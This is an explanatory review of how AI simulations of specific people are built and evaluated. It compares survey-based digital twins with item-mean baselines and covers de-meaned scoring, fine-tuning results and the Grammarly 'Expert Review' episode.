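# Checking whether AI simulations of specific people have competence or only the appearance of it

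## What a simulation of a specific person is, and what it would mean for it to be competent

A simulation of a specific person is an AI system set up to answer questions, or to act, as one identifiable individual would. It is nearly always a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, supplied with information about that individual. Market researchers use such simulations in place of survey participants, and other simulations imitate writers, chess champions or professional advisers. Many papers call them digital twins. Under the working definition in *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), a twin is built from answers that one real person has given and should respond to unfamiliar questions as that person would, with the same characteristic gaps in knowledge. The paper distinguishes twins from coarser "persona bots", which each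 represent a whole segment of the population. Researchers can combine twins to represent any segment, but they cannot break a segment down into its individual members.

In August 2025 the writing assistant Grammarly launched "Expert Review", a feature that put the names of authors and scholars on AI-written suggestions. In *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, the technology journalist Casey Newton describes trying it in March 2026 on a colleague's draft about a protest. A suggestion under the name of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, was to open with sensory imagery, such as "a chant echoing off glass towers or chalk dust in the air". Another, under the name of the journalist Kara Swisher, was to insert a narrative digression. Newton knows Swisher, and this was nothing like the blunt, funny suggestions she often gives him. Another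 journalist, Julia Angwin, found a clunky and oddly unspecific sentence under her name, according to a passage quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*. Angwin sued, and the company disabled the feature after wide criticism.

The suggestions were fluent, and Newton grants that telling writers to add sensory detail is reasonable, if limited, advice. Attaching Kara Swisher's name added a claim to authority. In Asaf's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities*, the philosopher John Kaag calls this "named scholarly authority as a design choice", meant to make the feedback feel more credible. A suggestion deserves Swisher's authority only if Swisher would be likely to make it on reading that draft and it is good advice, since people want Swisher's opinion because of a good record. Either condition can hold without the other, because an exact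 copy of a good editor would share that editor's blind spots, and plenty of sound advice comes from other people. Newton's verdict is one acquaintance's reading of a few suggestions. It is evidence against the first condition and weaker evidence about the second.

### How people build them

The simplest method is to give the model only a name. A persona prompt, the text that tells the model whom to be, can be as short as "edit this the way Casey Newton would". The model then has only what its training text contained about the person, which is a great deal for Stephen King and nothing for most people. A builder can also ask the model to write a long profile from memory and use that as the prompt, but this adds no information. In *mimeo*, Kassis (2026) tested both methods on four experts, with 20 questions about obscure positions that the experts had taken in public. The one-line persona gave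 a position other than the documented one in one to three answers, and the from-memory profile did so in three or four, depending on who graded. The same model without a persona never did so. Kassis says the counts are too small to be significant on their own, though all four graders recorded the same pattern. Telling a model to be somebody seems to make it less likely to decline to answer.

The next type of input is demographic facts. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) includes a version whose prompt contains 34 background variables about a respondent and none of their earlier answers. The model infers what someone of that description would probably say, so two people with identical entries get the same prediction, apart from random variation between runs, even if they disagree strongly in life. A self-written description gives the model a little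 more information about the individual. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked participants for a short paragraph on their background and personality. It contains whatever the person thought worth mentioning.

Past survey answers give the model much more to go on. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) uses a prompt that opens with the person's survey history or a condensed profile of it, then lists new questions and tells the model to respond as that person. The new questions are held out, meaning that the person has answered them but the simulation does not get the answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann used three models to build twins of 500 participants in a long-running German household panel, and compared a narrative summary of each person with the raw list of questions and answers.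 With the full history in the prompt, the raw list gave higher accuracy for every model. They also added questions in stages, ranked by entropy, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread across the options. A question that everyone answers the same way reveals little about any one person. Returns diminished beyond the 75 percent stage. When the full history is too long to include, software can retrieve only the earlier answers that resemble the new question in wording or meaning.

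A long interview adds reasons and life events that a questionnaire may not cover. Park and colleagues simulated 1,052 Americans by putting each person's full interview transcript into the prompt at every query, with an instruction to imitate that person, as described in Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025). Builders can also combine sources. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), the prompt for the fuller of the two twins contains demographics, an interview transcript and the results of personality scales.

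For people with a public record, the builder can draw on their writings. Kassis's tool, mimeo, takes a name, searches for essays, talks, interviews and books, groups the recurring ideas and writes a file that an AI agent loads before working. It also checks longer quotations against the saved source text, and in eight logged builds this check removed 41 of 311 quoted passages. A match shows that the words occur in the source, but not who said them, and one quotation that passed was attributed to the wrong person. A simpler alternative is to skip the file and run a keyword search over the same pages for each question. This method answered 15 to 17 of the 20 obscure questions correctly, while no version working from memory answered more than 10. The version using the mimeo file answered all 20, but Kassis had written the questions from the same collection of pages, so a perfect score was close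 to guaranteed.

All these methods change only what the model reads. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, through further training. Researchers have fine-tuned models on one person's work, such as the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Few people leave enough text for that, so much of the fine-tuning in this field uses other people's data. Park and colleagues trained a model on some participants' profiles and answers, then gave it the profile of a participant who was not in the training data. Centaur, a model that Kinzinger and Hartmann describe, was trained on ten million choices by more than 60,000 participants in psychology experiments. This training teaches a model how people in general get from a profile or a situation to an answer, but what is particular to one individual still has to come from that individual's data.

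No set of inputs covers a whole person, and Kinzinger and Hartmann call every digital twin "by design a lossy representation". If someone asks a twin that has only political survey answers how its subject would settle a quarrel with a neighbour, it will still reply fluently, because the base model, the general language model underneath, fills the gap with what its training makes likely. Nothing in the reply shows where the person's data ended. Kinzinger and Hartmann's review of earlier tests reports that twins' answers shrink toward the base model's prior, the answers it would tend to give without the personal data, and rely too much on demographic shortcuts.

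*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model as playing a part. It continues the text as the character in the prompt plausibly would, using material from the novels, biographies and interviews in its training data. The paper compares the model to an improvising performer rather than an actor with a script, because it commits to no single character in advance and narrows a range of possible ones as the conversation goes on. On this view, a simulated Swisher is a part that the model improvises from whatever material it has, and it may play that part differently on a second run.

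### Fidelity and ability

A simulation might reproduce a person's attitudes, knowledge or skills. Attitudes include opinions, preferences and personality traits. Knowledge covers the facts a person knows, and a good copy would also lack the knowledge the person lacks. Skills are things the person can do, such as playing chess, editing a draft or choosing which research problem to work on. Kassis uses the word "taste" for the part of expertise that selects among possible moves, including the sense of when to stop. He doubts that a public record captures all of it, since experts cannot fully state what they know. A recognizable voice is separate from these abilities and much easier to reproduce. On short advisory questions, AI judges could tell well above chance which of four experts the model was playing, even when the prompt was a single line.

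Two standards apply to simulations of specific people. Fidelity is how closely the simulation's answers or actions match the person's, mistakes included. Ability is how well the simulation does the task itself, scored against correct answers or real outcomes. Attitudes have no correct answers, so only fidelity applies to them. Both standards apply to knowledge and skills, and a simulation can do well on one and poorly on the other.

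A simulation that reproduces a person's answers with high fidelity must have roughly the person's level of ability, but it can match that level and still have poor fidelity. If a person gets 70 of 100 quiz questions right, a simulation that gets all 100 right will agree with the person on exactly 70, because it differs from the person on every mistake. In general, if the two give the same answer to a share *f* of the questions, their scores can differ by at most 1 − *f*, since they disagree on any question that only one of them gets right. Agreement on 95 percent of answers therefore keeps the simulation's score within five percentage points of the person's. But two test-takers who each get 70 right may agree on as few as 40 answers, if they get different questions wrong.

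| | Faithful to the person | Unfaithful to the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Does the task well** | A simulated chess champion chooses the champion's own moves and wins with them | A simulated club player finds moves the real player would miss, and beats opponents the real player loses to |
| **Does the task badly** | A simulated algebra pupil makes the same sign errors as the real pupil | The "Expert Review" suggestion under Swisher's name, by Newton's account: unlike Swisher's advice, and of dubious value |

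A simulated club player that plays better than the real one is a failure for some uses but not others. Someone who only wants good moves can still use it, even though it is mislabelled as that player. But a coach can't use it to learn which positions will trouble the real player. By contrast, a simulated pupil with the real pupil's limitations is valuable to a teacher testing a worksheet but useless as a tutor.

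### Competence and performance

A score records what a system did on one set of tasks, which may differ from what it can do in general. Linguistics makes a similar distinction between performance and competence. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) defined competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker with unlimited memory and no distractions. Real speakers make false starts and change plans as they talk. They also avoid some awkward sentences that the grammar permits, such as "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up". Linguists therefore have to infer the system of rules from imperfect behaviour. Chomsky adds that speakers' reports about their own competence may be wrong. This matters for any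 simulation that draws on an interview, because the transcript may include sincere but inaccurate descriptions of the person's skills.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction between competence and performance to machines, mostly to image recognition. It defines competence as what a system knows, and performance as what it does when prompted to show that knowledge. Humans and machines can perform alike for different underlying reasons, so a machine that scores well may not have the expected ability. They can also perform differently despite having similar underlying abilities, because something superficial hinders one of them.

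The more familiar worry about simulated people is that a model may match a scientist's style, or reuse the scientist's old methods, without approaching problems in anything like the way the scientist does. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* They collected the papers of 217 AI researchers, gave models each researcher's work on earlier topics, and asked for the reasoning behind that researcher's papers on the most recent topic. A researcher's way of framing problems should carry over to the new topic, while methods copied from the old papers should help little. The design is sensible, but its weak point is that another language model rates how well the reasoning fits the author.

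The second direction gets less attention. Firestone's example is the infant who drops a toy without seeming to expect it to fall. Poor motor control may explain the dropping, and infants stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. With machines, the obstacle may be the answer format. Image classifiers label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle". This looks absurd, but people who have to choose from the same short list of labels tend to agree with the machine more often than chance.

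Simulated experts also face such obstacles. In one of Kassis's trials, the agent could choose whether to open an expert's file, and it did so in 5 of 16 runs. A poor result in the other 11 runs would not have been evidence about the file's quality.

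## How to measure whether a simulation follows the person or the average

Newton could judge the advice under Kara Swisher's name because he knows her. Researchers who simulate hundreds of survey participants can't know them all personally, so they hold back some of each person's answers and score the simulation against those. The choice of score matters a lot because people agree about many things. For example, most enjoy a meal with friends and few enjoy waiting at airports. A model that predicts the typical answer to every question will match most people fairly well without using information about any one of them. Some common scores give full credit for this, and others give none.

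### The common scores

When a question has a list of unordered options, accuracy is the share of questions on which the simulation picks the person's option. Rating scales allow partial credit for a near miss. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, use this formula and average the result over participants:

accuracy = 1 − |simulation's answer − person's answer| ÷ (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

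On a scale from 1 to 7, a prediction of 6 for someone who answered 5 is off by 1 out of a possible 6, so its accuracy is 0.833. Even random answers averaged 0.629 in Peng and colleagues' data, so a score such as 0.75 is less impressive than it looks.

People don't repeat their own answers perfectly either. Many researchers therefore divide by test-retest agreement, which is how closely people match their own earlier answers when someone asks them again:

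normalised accuracy = simulation's accuracy ÷ people's test-retest accuracy

Much of the work in this field uses Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 people each answered more than 500 questions. Its original twins had an accuracy of 71.7 percent, which is about 87.7 percent of the human retest figure, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026). Dividing by the retest figure is reasonable, but it raises every score, including the score of a prediction that ignores the person. In the data of Park and colleagues, participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5 percent of the time. Giving everybody the sample's most common answer is right 59.3 percent of the time, or about 0.75 after the division. (Some papers use "normalized accuracy" for the first formula instead.)

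Correlation measures whether high predictions go with high answers, on a scale from −1 to 1. Researchers compute it in two ways, which Zhang and Ma call profile correlation and item-level correlation in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026). A profile correlation compares one person's predicted and actual answers across questions, and it is high when the simulation predicts which questions that person rates highly. An item-level correlation compares predicted and actual answers to one question across people, so it is high only when the simulation predicts who gives the higher answers.

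An invented example shows how much these scores can differ. Four people rate three statements from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Simulation A predicts 6, 4 and 2 for everybody. Simulation B makes separate predictions for each person, given in brackets.

| | "I enjoy meals with friends" | "I follow local politics" | "I enjoy waiting at airports" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 (6) | 3 (2) | 2 (3) |
| Ben | 6 (5) | 5 (4) | 1 (2) |
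| Chloe | 6 (5) | 4 (3) | 3 (4) |
| Dev | 5 (4) | 4 (3) | 2 (3) |
| Average answer | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Simulation A is off by half a point on average, so its accuracy is 0.917. Its profile correlations lie between 0.94 and 0.98, because all four people like meals more than politics and politics more than airports. But it predicts the same answer for all four people on each question, which leaves the item-level correlation undefined, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero. Simulation B misses every answer by one point, so its accuracy is 0.833, and its profile correlations are also lower, averaging 0.83 against 0.96. Yet it puts the four people in exactly the right order on every question, with an item-level correlation of 1. Accuracy and profile correlation both favor Simulation A, even though it contains no information specific to Ana, Ben, Chloe or Dev.

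Real data show the same divergence. Zhang and Ma ran several models on Twin-2K-500 and got accuracies of 67.8 to 72.0 percent, with medium to large profile correlations. But most item-level correlations were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than a random baseline. Park and colleagues had participants play five economic games for real money. The interview-based simulation's choices correlated 0.48 with a person's choices across the five games, but only 0.11 across people within a game. The first figure is higher largely because the same games draw larger amounts from nearly everyone. People's own choices correlated 0.90 and 0.44 with their choices on a retest, so even a very good simulation would have scored lower on the second measure.

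Giving a simulation more information can also raise one kind of score much more than the other. Peng and colleagues compared simulations that had only demographic facts with simulations that had each person's full survey record. For one outcome, a rating of how much people felt a lack of control, the full record raised the item-level correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

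### Comparing the simulation with the average answer

Simulation A is an example of what Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) call the item-mean baseline in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. For each question, the baseline predicts that everyone will give the item mean, which is the average human answer. To keep a person's own answer out of the prediction, the researchers split the participants into five groups and predicted each group's answers from the averages of the other four. They then scored this baseline and the simulations on the same answers in four public datasets.

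| Dataset | Model | Simulation's accuracy | Item-mean baseline's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 new studies with Twin-2K-500 participants, run from Columbia University | GPT-4.1 with full survey record | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| American National Election Studies, 2016 | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments | Socrates, a model fine-tuned on 170 of the experiments and tested on the other 40 | 71.4 | 73.3 |

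Scores can only be compared within a row, because the accuracy formulas differ between rows. The baseline scored higher than the simulation in all four rows, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. It also came closer to human consistency on Twin-2K-500, where it reached 92.6 percent of people's retest accuracy and the simulation reached 89.0 percent.

This comparison favors the baseline, which uses other people's answers to the very question it predicts, while the model sees none of them. Anyone who has those answers has already run the survey, and people usually build a simulation because nobody has. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* leaves out majority-answer baselines for this reason. That is a good reason not to treat the item mean as an alternative to a simulation, but it is still the right standard for testing a claim about individuals. If a prediction that uses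 no information about the person scores 76.9, then a score of 75.8 can't be evidence that the simulation captures that person.

Only a few studies have made the comparison. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers that propose, use or test language models as substitutes for human respondents. Of the 52 empirical papers that supported such use, 35 checked only averages or other group-level results. Another 11 compared the spread or shape of the answers. Only 6 scored predictions against each participant's own answers over several questions, and none reported an item-mean baseline. The coding rules were strict, so some of the 35 may have evaluated personalisation in another way.

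One of those six papers was the 2024 version of the interview study by Park and colleagues. Their 2026 revision does include such a baseline, and the simulations given interviews clearly beat it. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, the most common answer was right 59.3 percent of the time. Simulations with only demographic facts got 60.4 percent, those with an interview 69.4 percent, and those with both interview and survey answers 72.8 percent. These simulations used Claude Opus 5.5, but the newer model isn't the main reason they beat the baseline, since the older GPT-4o got 65.6 percent with interviews and 68.3 percent with both. The match between inputs and questions probably matters more. The interviews cover family, work, religion and politics, as the survey does. They contain explicit answers to about one question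 in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

Park and colleagues also compared each simulation with the same model given no information about anybody, a baseline that needs no human answers. This let them test directly whether a simulation agreed more with the generic model or with the person it simulated. The demographic simulation matched the generic answers 75 percent of the time and the person's answers 61 percent. With interview and survey answers, the simulation matched the generic answers 64 percent of the time and the person's answers 73 percent. They ran the test on 200 people, and a builder can do it with a sample that small.

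Averaging errors over everyone can also hide poor results for people far from the average. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-question personality questionnaire as that person. They compared the results with scores drawn from the general population and with the model's answers when it had no posts. The posts did not consistently help. The models did best on people near the middle of each trait. For people with very high or very low scores, they often stayed near the centre, or did well at one end of the scale and badly at the other. A model that treats everybody as average will have small errors for people who are average on a trait, so Di Cursi and colleagues report errors separately for low, middle and high scorers. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral, which are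 old models by now, so the method will stay useful longer than the scores.

### Scoring only the deviations

A simulation can lose to the item mean and still contain information about individuals, as Simulation B does. To isolate that information, Ahn and colleagues remove the average before scoring. They first put all answers on a scale from 0 to 100, so that a 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 becomes 66.7. They then write each answer as

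person's answer = item mean + deviation

If the average rating for local politics is 50 and Ben's rating is 67, Ben's deviation is +17. They subtract the same human item mean from the simulation's prediction, which gives a predicted deviation. The score is

de-meaned R² = (correlation between actual and predicted deviations)²

computed over every pair of a person and a question in the dataset. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variation in people's deviations that the predictions account for through a straight-line relationship. Predicting the item mean for everyone gets no credit, since every predicted deviation is then zero.

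In the invented example, Simulation B ranks everybody correctly but has a de-meaned R² of 0.36, because its average for each question is wrong by one point, in different directions for different questions. Subtracting Simulation B's own averages instead of the human ones would give it a perfect 1. Ahn and colleagues tried both on the Columbia data. The score was 4.44 percent with the human averages and 5.70 percent with the model's own, so wrong averages explain little of the poor result.

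Across the four datasets, de-meaned R² was 1.83 percent in SocSci210, 4.44 percent in the Columbia studies, 5.28 percent in Twin-2K-500 and 10.77 percent in the election survey. The election survey figure is based on four questions and comes almost entirely from two of them. The model accounted for 21 percent of the variation in ideology and 19 percent in party identification, but 5 percent in political interest and 0.05 percent in patriotism.

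A shuffling test can show whether simulations with scores this low contain any personal information. Within each Columbia study, Ahn and colleagues reassigned each participant's predictions to another participant and recomputed the score. Shuffling breaks only the link between a prediction and its person, leaving the average and spread of the predictions for each question unchanged. Over 10,000 shuffles, de-meaned R² averaged 0.002 percent and never exceeded 0.036 percent, against 4.44 percent with the correct pairing, so the simulations do contain some personal information. The test takes almost no extra computation because it reuses existing predictions. Simulation A's scores would not change at all under shuffling, because it follows only the average.

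The model does use what it has been told about the person, and the right person's data make a difference that chance can't explain, but the difference is small in practical terms. A de-meaned R² of 5.28 percent, the Twin-2K-500 figure, corresponds to a correlation of 0.23. If answers and predictions followed bell curves, a correlation of that size would put two randomly chosen people in the right order on a question about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. That might help a researcher who wants a slightly better guess about who in a large group leans which way, but it is far too weak to predict what one particular person would answer. Ahn and colleagues cite a weaker result, a median item-level correlation of 0.028, from *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, which warns that good held-out accuracy does not establish how many human participants a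 researcher can do without.

### How much of a deviation is predictable

A low score would be excusable if deviations were mostly random. People misread questions, click carelessly and change their minds, and no simulation can predict that. A single answer can't separate this noise from a lasting difference between people, but two answers to the same question can. Twin-2K-500 contains such pairs, collected about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues analysed 49 of the repeated questions and split each deviation further:

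deviation = stable signal + noise

The stable signal is the part common to both occasions. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, the two deviations have only the stable signal in common, and the correlation between them equals

variance of stable signal ÷ (variance of stable signal + variance of noise)

That correlation was 0.612, so stable signal makes up 61.2 percent of the variation in deviations and noise makes up the other 38.8 percent. No predictor could expect a de-meaned R² above 61.2 percent. The model reached 5.28 percent, about a twelfth of that maximum.

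A person's own earlier answer doesn't reach the limit either, because it also contains noise. Its de-meaned R², the square of the retest correlation, is about 37 percent. A simulation that captured someone's stable views without the noise would predict their next answer better than their previous answer does, so test-retest agreement is a useful benchmark but not an upper limit.

The last step divides the stable signal:

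stable signal = general tendency + question-specific part

Some people give higher ratings than others to almost everything. A person's general tendency is their average deviation over all the questions, and the question-specific part is the rest of their deviation. Of the 61.2 points of stable signal, the general tendency accounts for 6.4 and the question-specific part for 54.8.

The question-specific part includes broad outlooks as well as isolated quirks. A committed conservative rates some policies much higher than the average person does and others much lower. One outlook produces all these deviations, but they roughly cancel in the conservative's overall average, so a two-part split assigns them to the question-specific part. This part contains most of what people would call someone's views or personality, and it matters most for simulating a specific person.

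The Twin-2K-500 simulation recovered about a tenth of it. People's own earlier answers to the same questions, which the model never saw, recovered 58 percent. For the general tendency, the simulation recovered 32 percent and the earlier answers recovered 88 percent.

These averages combine kinds of question on which the model performed very differently. The question-specific signal it recovered came to 13.4 percent of the variation in deviations on ten questions about participants' own support for policies, but only 0.4 percent on the 29 questions outside the policy task. People were only slightly less consistent on those 29, where the stable question-specific part made up 49.7 percent of the variation, compared with 55.7 percent for the policy questions. The model probably did worse on the 29 questions because the survey records contain a lot about politics and little that is relevant to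 the other questions, but Ahn and colleagues point out that the comparison can't show whether the information was missing or the model failed to use it.

The main analysis includes only answers on ordered scales with fixed endpoints. It leaves out choices between unordered categories, open numerical estimates and scores for correctness, so it is evidence about attitudes and judgements, not about what people know or can do. The 61.2 percent figure comes from one dataset, Twin-2K-500. Participants in the Columbia studies answered each question only once, so the estimate that the model recovered 9.0 percent of the question-specific part there relies on the Twin-2K-500 figure.

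Park and colleagues' results suggest that simulations can do much better on attitude surveys when their inputs are closely related to the questions. On ordered General Social Survey questions, their combined simulation had an average item-level correlation of 0.64 with participants' answers, compared with 0.76 between participants' original answers and their retest. They estimated these correlations for the continuous attitude behind the answer categories, which usually gives higher values than an ordinary correlation, so the 0.64 is not directly comparable with the 0.23 above. Still, this difference in method alone is not a plausible explanation for such a wide gap.

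### More information, other models and fine-tuning

A builder whose simulation misses this much stable signal can add information, change the model or train it. Ahn and colleagues examined all three. In the Columbia data, using GPT-4.1 with no randomness in its output, de-meaned R² rose from 0.10 percent with no personal information to 2.19 percent with demographics and 4.44 percent with the full survey record.

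Newer models did not help. With the full record, GPT-5 scored 2.19 percent and Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.81 percent. Both ran at default settings, which add some randomness, so they should be compared with GPT-4.1 at its default setting, which scored 3.05 percent.

Ridge regression, a much simpler method, extracted more signal from the same records. It fits a weighted sum of the inputs and penalises large weights, which keeps it from fitting chance patterns when there are hundreds of inputs. For each question, Ahn and colleagues trained a separate regression on other participants' records and answers, then predicted the answers of people outside the training group. The regressions scored 9.00 percent in the Columbia data and 15.35 percent in Twin-2K-500, against 4.44 and 5.28 percent for the language model. They had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the target question,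 but their scores still show that the records contain at least two to three times as much usable signal as the language model extracted.

Such training does not always give a decisive advantage. Park and colleagues trained decision trees on other participants' answers in a similar way, and the trees reached 72.6 percent accuracy on the General Social Survey. Their combined simulation reached 72.8 percent without that training.

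The most surprising result was that fine-tuning made the spread of simulated answers more realistic but the answers less accurate, so measuring spread alone can mislead. Simulated answers usually vary less than human ones. In the Columbia data, fine-tuning on participants' earlier answers raised the typical spread for a question from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread. But the question-specific signal that the model recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percent of the variation in deviations, and the gap between the model's averages and the human ones grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points. In Twin-2K-500, a fine-tuned model's recovery fell from 5.67 to 0.52 percent.

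Shuffling real answers among people shows how this can happen. If Ana gets Ben's answers, Ben gets Chloe's and so on, the spread stays the same as in the real data, but the predictions are useless for any individual. Fine-tuning apparently taught the model to vary its answers as a population does, but not to match those answers to the right people.

In SocSci210, scores depended on whether the model had been trained on the experiments. One fine-tuned version scored 7.57 percent on the experiments used in its training and 0.73 percent on the others. GPT-4o-mini, without that training, scored 1.50 and 1.77 percent. The one clear success for fine-tuning also involved questions the model had been trained on. Park and colleagues trained an open model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, and its accuracy on new people rose from 69.0 to 75.2 percent. With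 demographics in place of the interviews and surveys, the trained model reached only 62.2 percent.

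## How well simulations reproduce people's attitudes and choices

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the best-known trial of simulated individuals, recruited 1,052 American adults, each of whom talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, which began with the person's life story, and added its own follow-up questions. Participants then answered the General Social Survey and a 44-question personality inventory, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

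The table gives results on three of the tasks from the November 2026 revision, which uses Claude Opus 5.5. Survey accuracy is the share of answers that match exactly. The other two columns give the average error, so lower is better.

| Prediction | General Social Survey: accuracy | Personality traits: error on a scale from 1 to 5 | Economic games: error on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common or average answer for everybody | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
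| Simulation with demographics | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Simulation with interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Simulation with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The participants themselves, two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

On the survey, simulations given a person's demographics close about a twentieth of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Simulations given an interview close half of the gap, and those given an interview and survey answers close two thirds. The open model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned on other participants' answers reached 75.2 percent accuracy, closing almost four fifths of the gap.

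Most of the two-hour interview was unnecessary. Deleting a random 80 percent of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered it to 68.7 percent, so the model relies on what people report and hardly at all on how they talk. The model has to infer some answers. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Survey answers alone did as well overall as the interview alone, but the interview was better for background, work, religion, class and well-being, while the survey answers were better for attitudes.

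When predicting a personality trait, the researchers removed every question about that trait from the survey answers in the prompt. A simulation given only demographics was no more accurate than guessing the average score for everyone. Adding the interview and survey answers closed about half of the gap between that result and people's own consistency.

### The 85 percent figure

The 2024 version is famous for a different number, 85 percent. It comes from this division:

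68.85 percent (simulation's accuracy) ÷ 81.25 percent (people's retest accuracy) = 0.85

The simulation therefore gave the person's own answer to about 69 questions in 100, not 85. Most of the 85 percent requires no knowledge of the individual, since always guessing the most common answer scores 75 percent on the same ratio in the 2026 data. Simulations given only demographics scored 71 percent in the 2024 version. With GPT-4o, the older model, simulations based on interviews closed only about three tenths of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency.

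The figure also covers only the survey. For the economic games, the corresponding ratio, based on correlations, was 0.66. Using the interview did not reduce the error in the games compared with using demographics.

Peng and colleagues also objected that the interviews were not public, so outsiders could not judge how far the survey questions overlapped with what participants had already told the interviewer. For the revision, Park and colleagues screened all 54,694 pairings of a survey question with an interview question and removed 27 survey questions worded the same or nearly the same as an interview question. On the remaining questions GPT-4o scored 65.6 percent and the ratio was 0.83, so overlap can't have produced much of the original result. The transcripts are still private, so nobody outside the project can repeat the test. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company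 that develops simulations of human behaviour, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.

### Choices with money at stake

In the games, participants made decisions instead of giving opinions. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum of money with another, who has no say. In the trust game, one player sends money that grows before it reaches the other, who decides how much to return. Participants played both roles in the trust game. They also played a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, where each person chooses how much to put into a common pot.

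Adding self-report did not make the simulations more accurate here. Their errors were all between 0.27 and 0.29, about the same as the error from predicting the average choice for everybody. The correlation between simulated and real choices fell from 0.56 with demographics to between 0.45 and 0.50 with interviews, survey answers or both, although the drop was not statistically significant for interviews alone. There was room to improve, though less than on the survey, since predicting people's choices from their own earlier ones gave an error of 0.21. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the simulated players choosing too much like someone maximising their earnings. They suggest that an interview shows what people value but not how those values hold up against material incentives or concern for reputation.

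Fine-tuning lowered the error to 0.24, but it did so by making the model give nearly everyone the same answer. A constant guess can score better than the average choice because the median, not the mean, minimises average absolute error. The model also contributed too much to others, whereas before fine-tuning it had been too selfish. Kinzinger and Hartmann report similar evidence from the Centaur study, where giving a chat model a persona did not improve its predictions of individuals on a large collection of behavioural experiments.

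The five experiments tested whether simulated participants react to a treatment as real ones do. In one, people judged how much harm an act had caused, and the experimenters varied whether it seemed intentional. The simulations got the relative size of the effects mostly right, with a correlation of 0.92 for the version with interviews and survey answers. But they exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, and by 8.2 with demographics alone. This is a serious problem for using simulations to plan experiments, because the sample an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. A researcher who believed an effect was 4.9 times its true size would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the participants required.

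One of the experiments found no significant effect in people. Simulations given demographics produced a significant effect, and those given survey answers produced one in the opposite direction. Simulations given interviews correctly showed no significant effect, but a single null result is weak evidence of accuracy.

### New studies with the Twin-2K-500 participants

For the public dataset in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), participants spent an average of 145 minutes over four waves answering 14 demographic questions, 279 about personality, 85 about cognitive abilities, 34 about economic preferences, 48 from well-known experiments on judgement and 40 about prices. The first simulations answered 17 held-out tasks, and more than a dozen variations in prompt format, model and training gave similar accuracy. Peng and colleagues point out that this first test lacked a comparison with a simulation given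 only demographics, and that it used famous experiments the model might have read about in training.

They therefore invited the same people back for 19 new studies, which had 1,784 participants and measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or attitudes to hiring algorithms. They registered the studies and outcomes in advance and published the results in *Science Advances* in September 2026. GPT-4.1 answered every question in the role of each participant, using varying amounts of information.

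| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Item-level correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers instead of a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full survey record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

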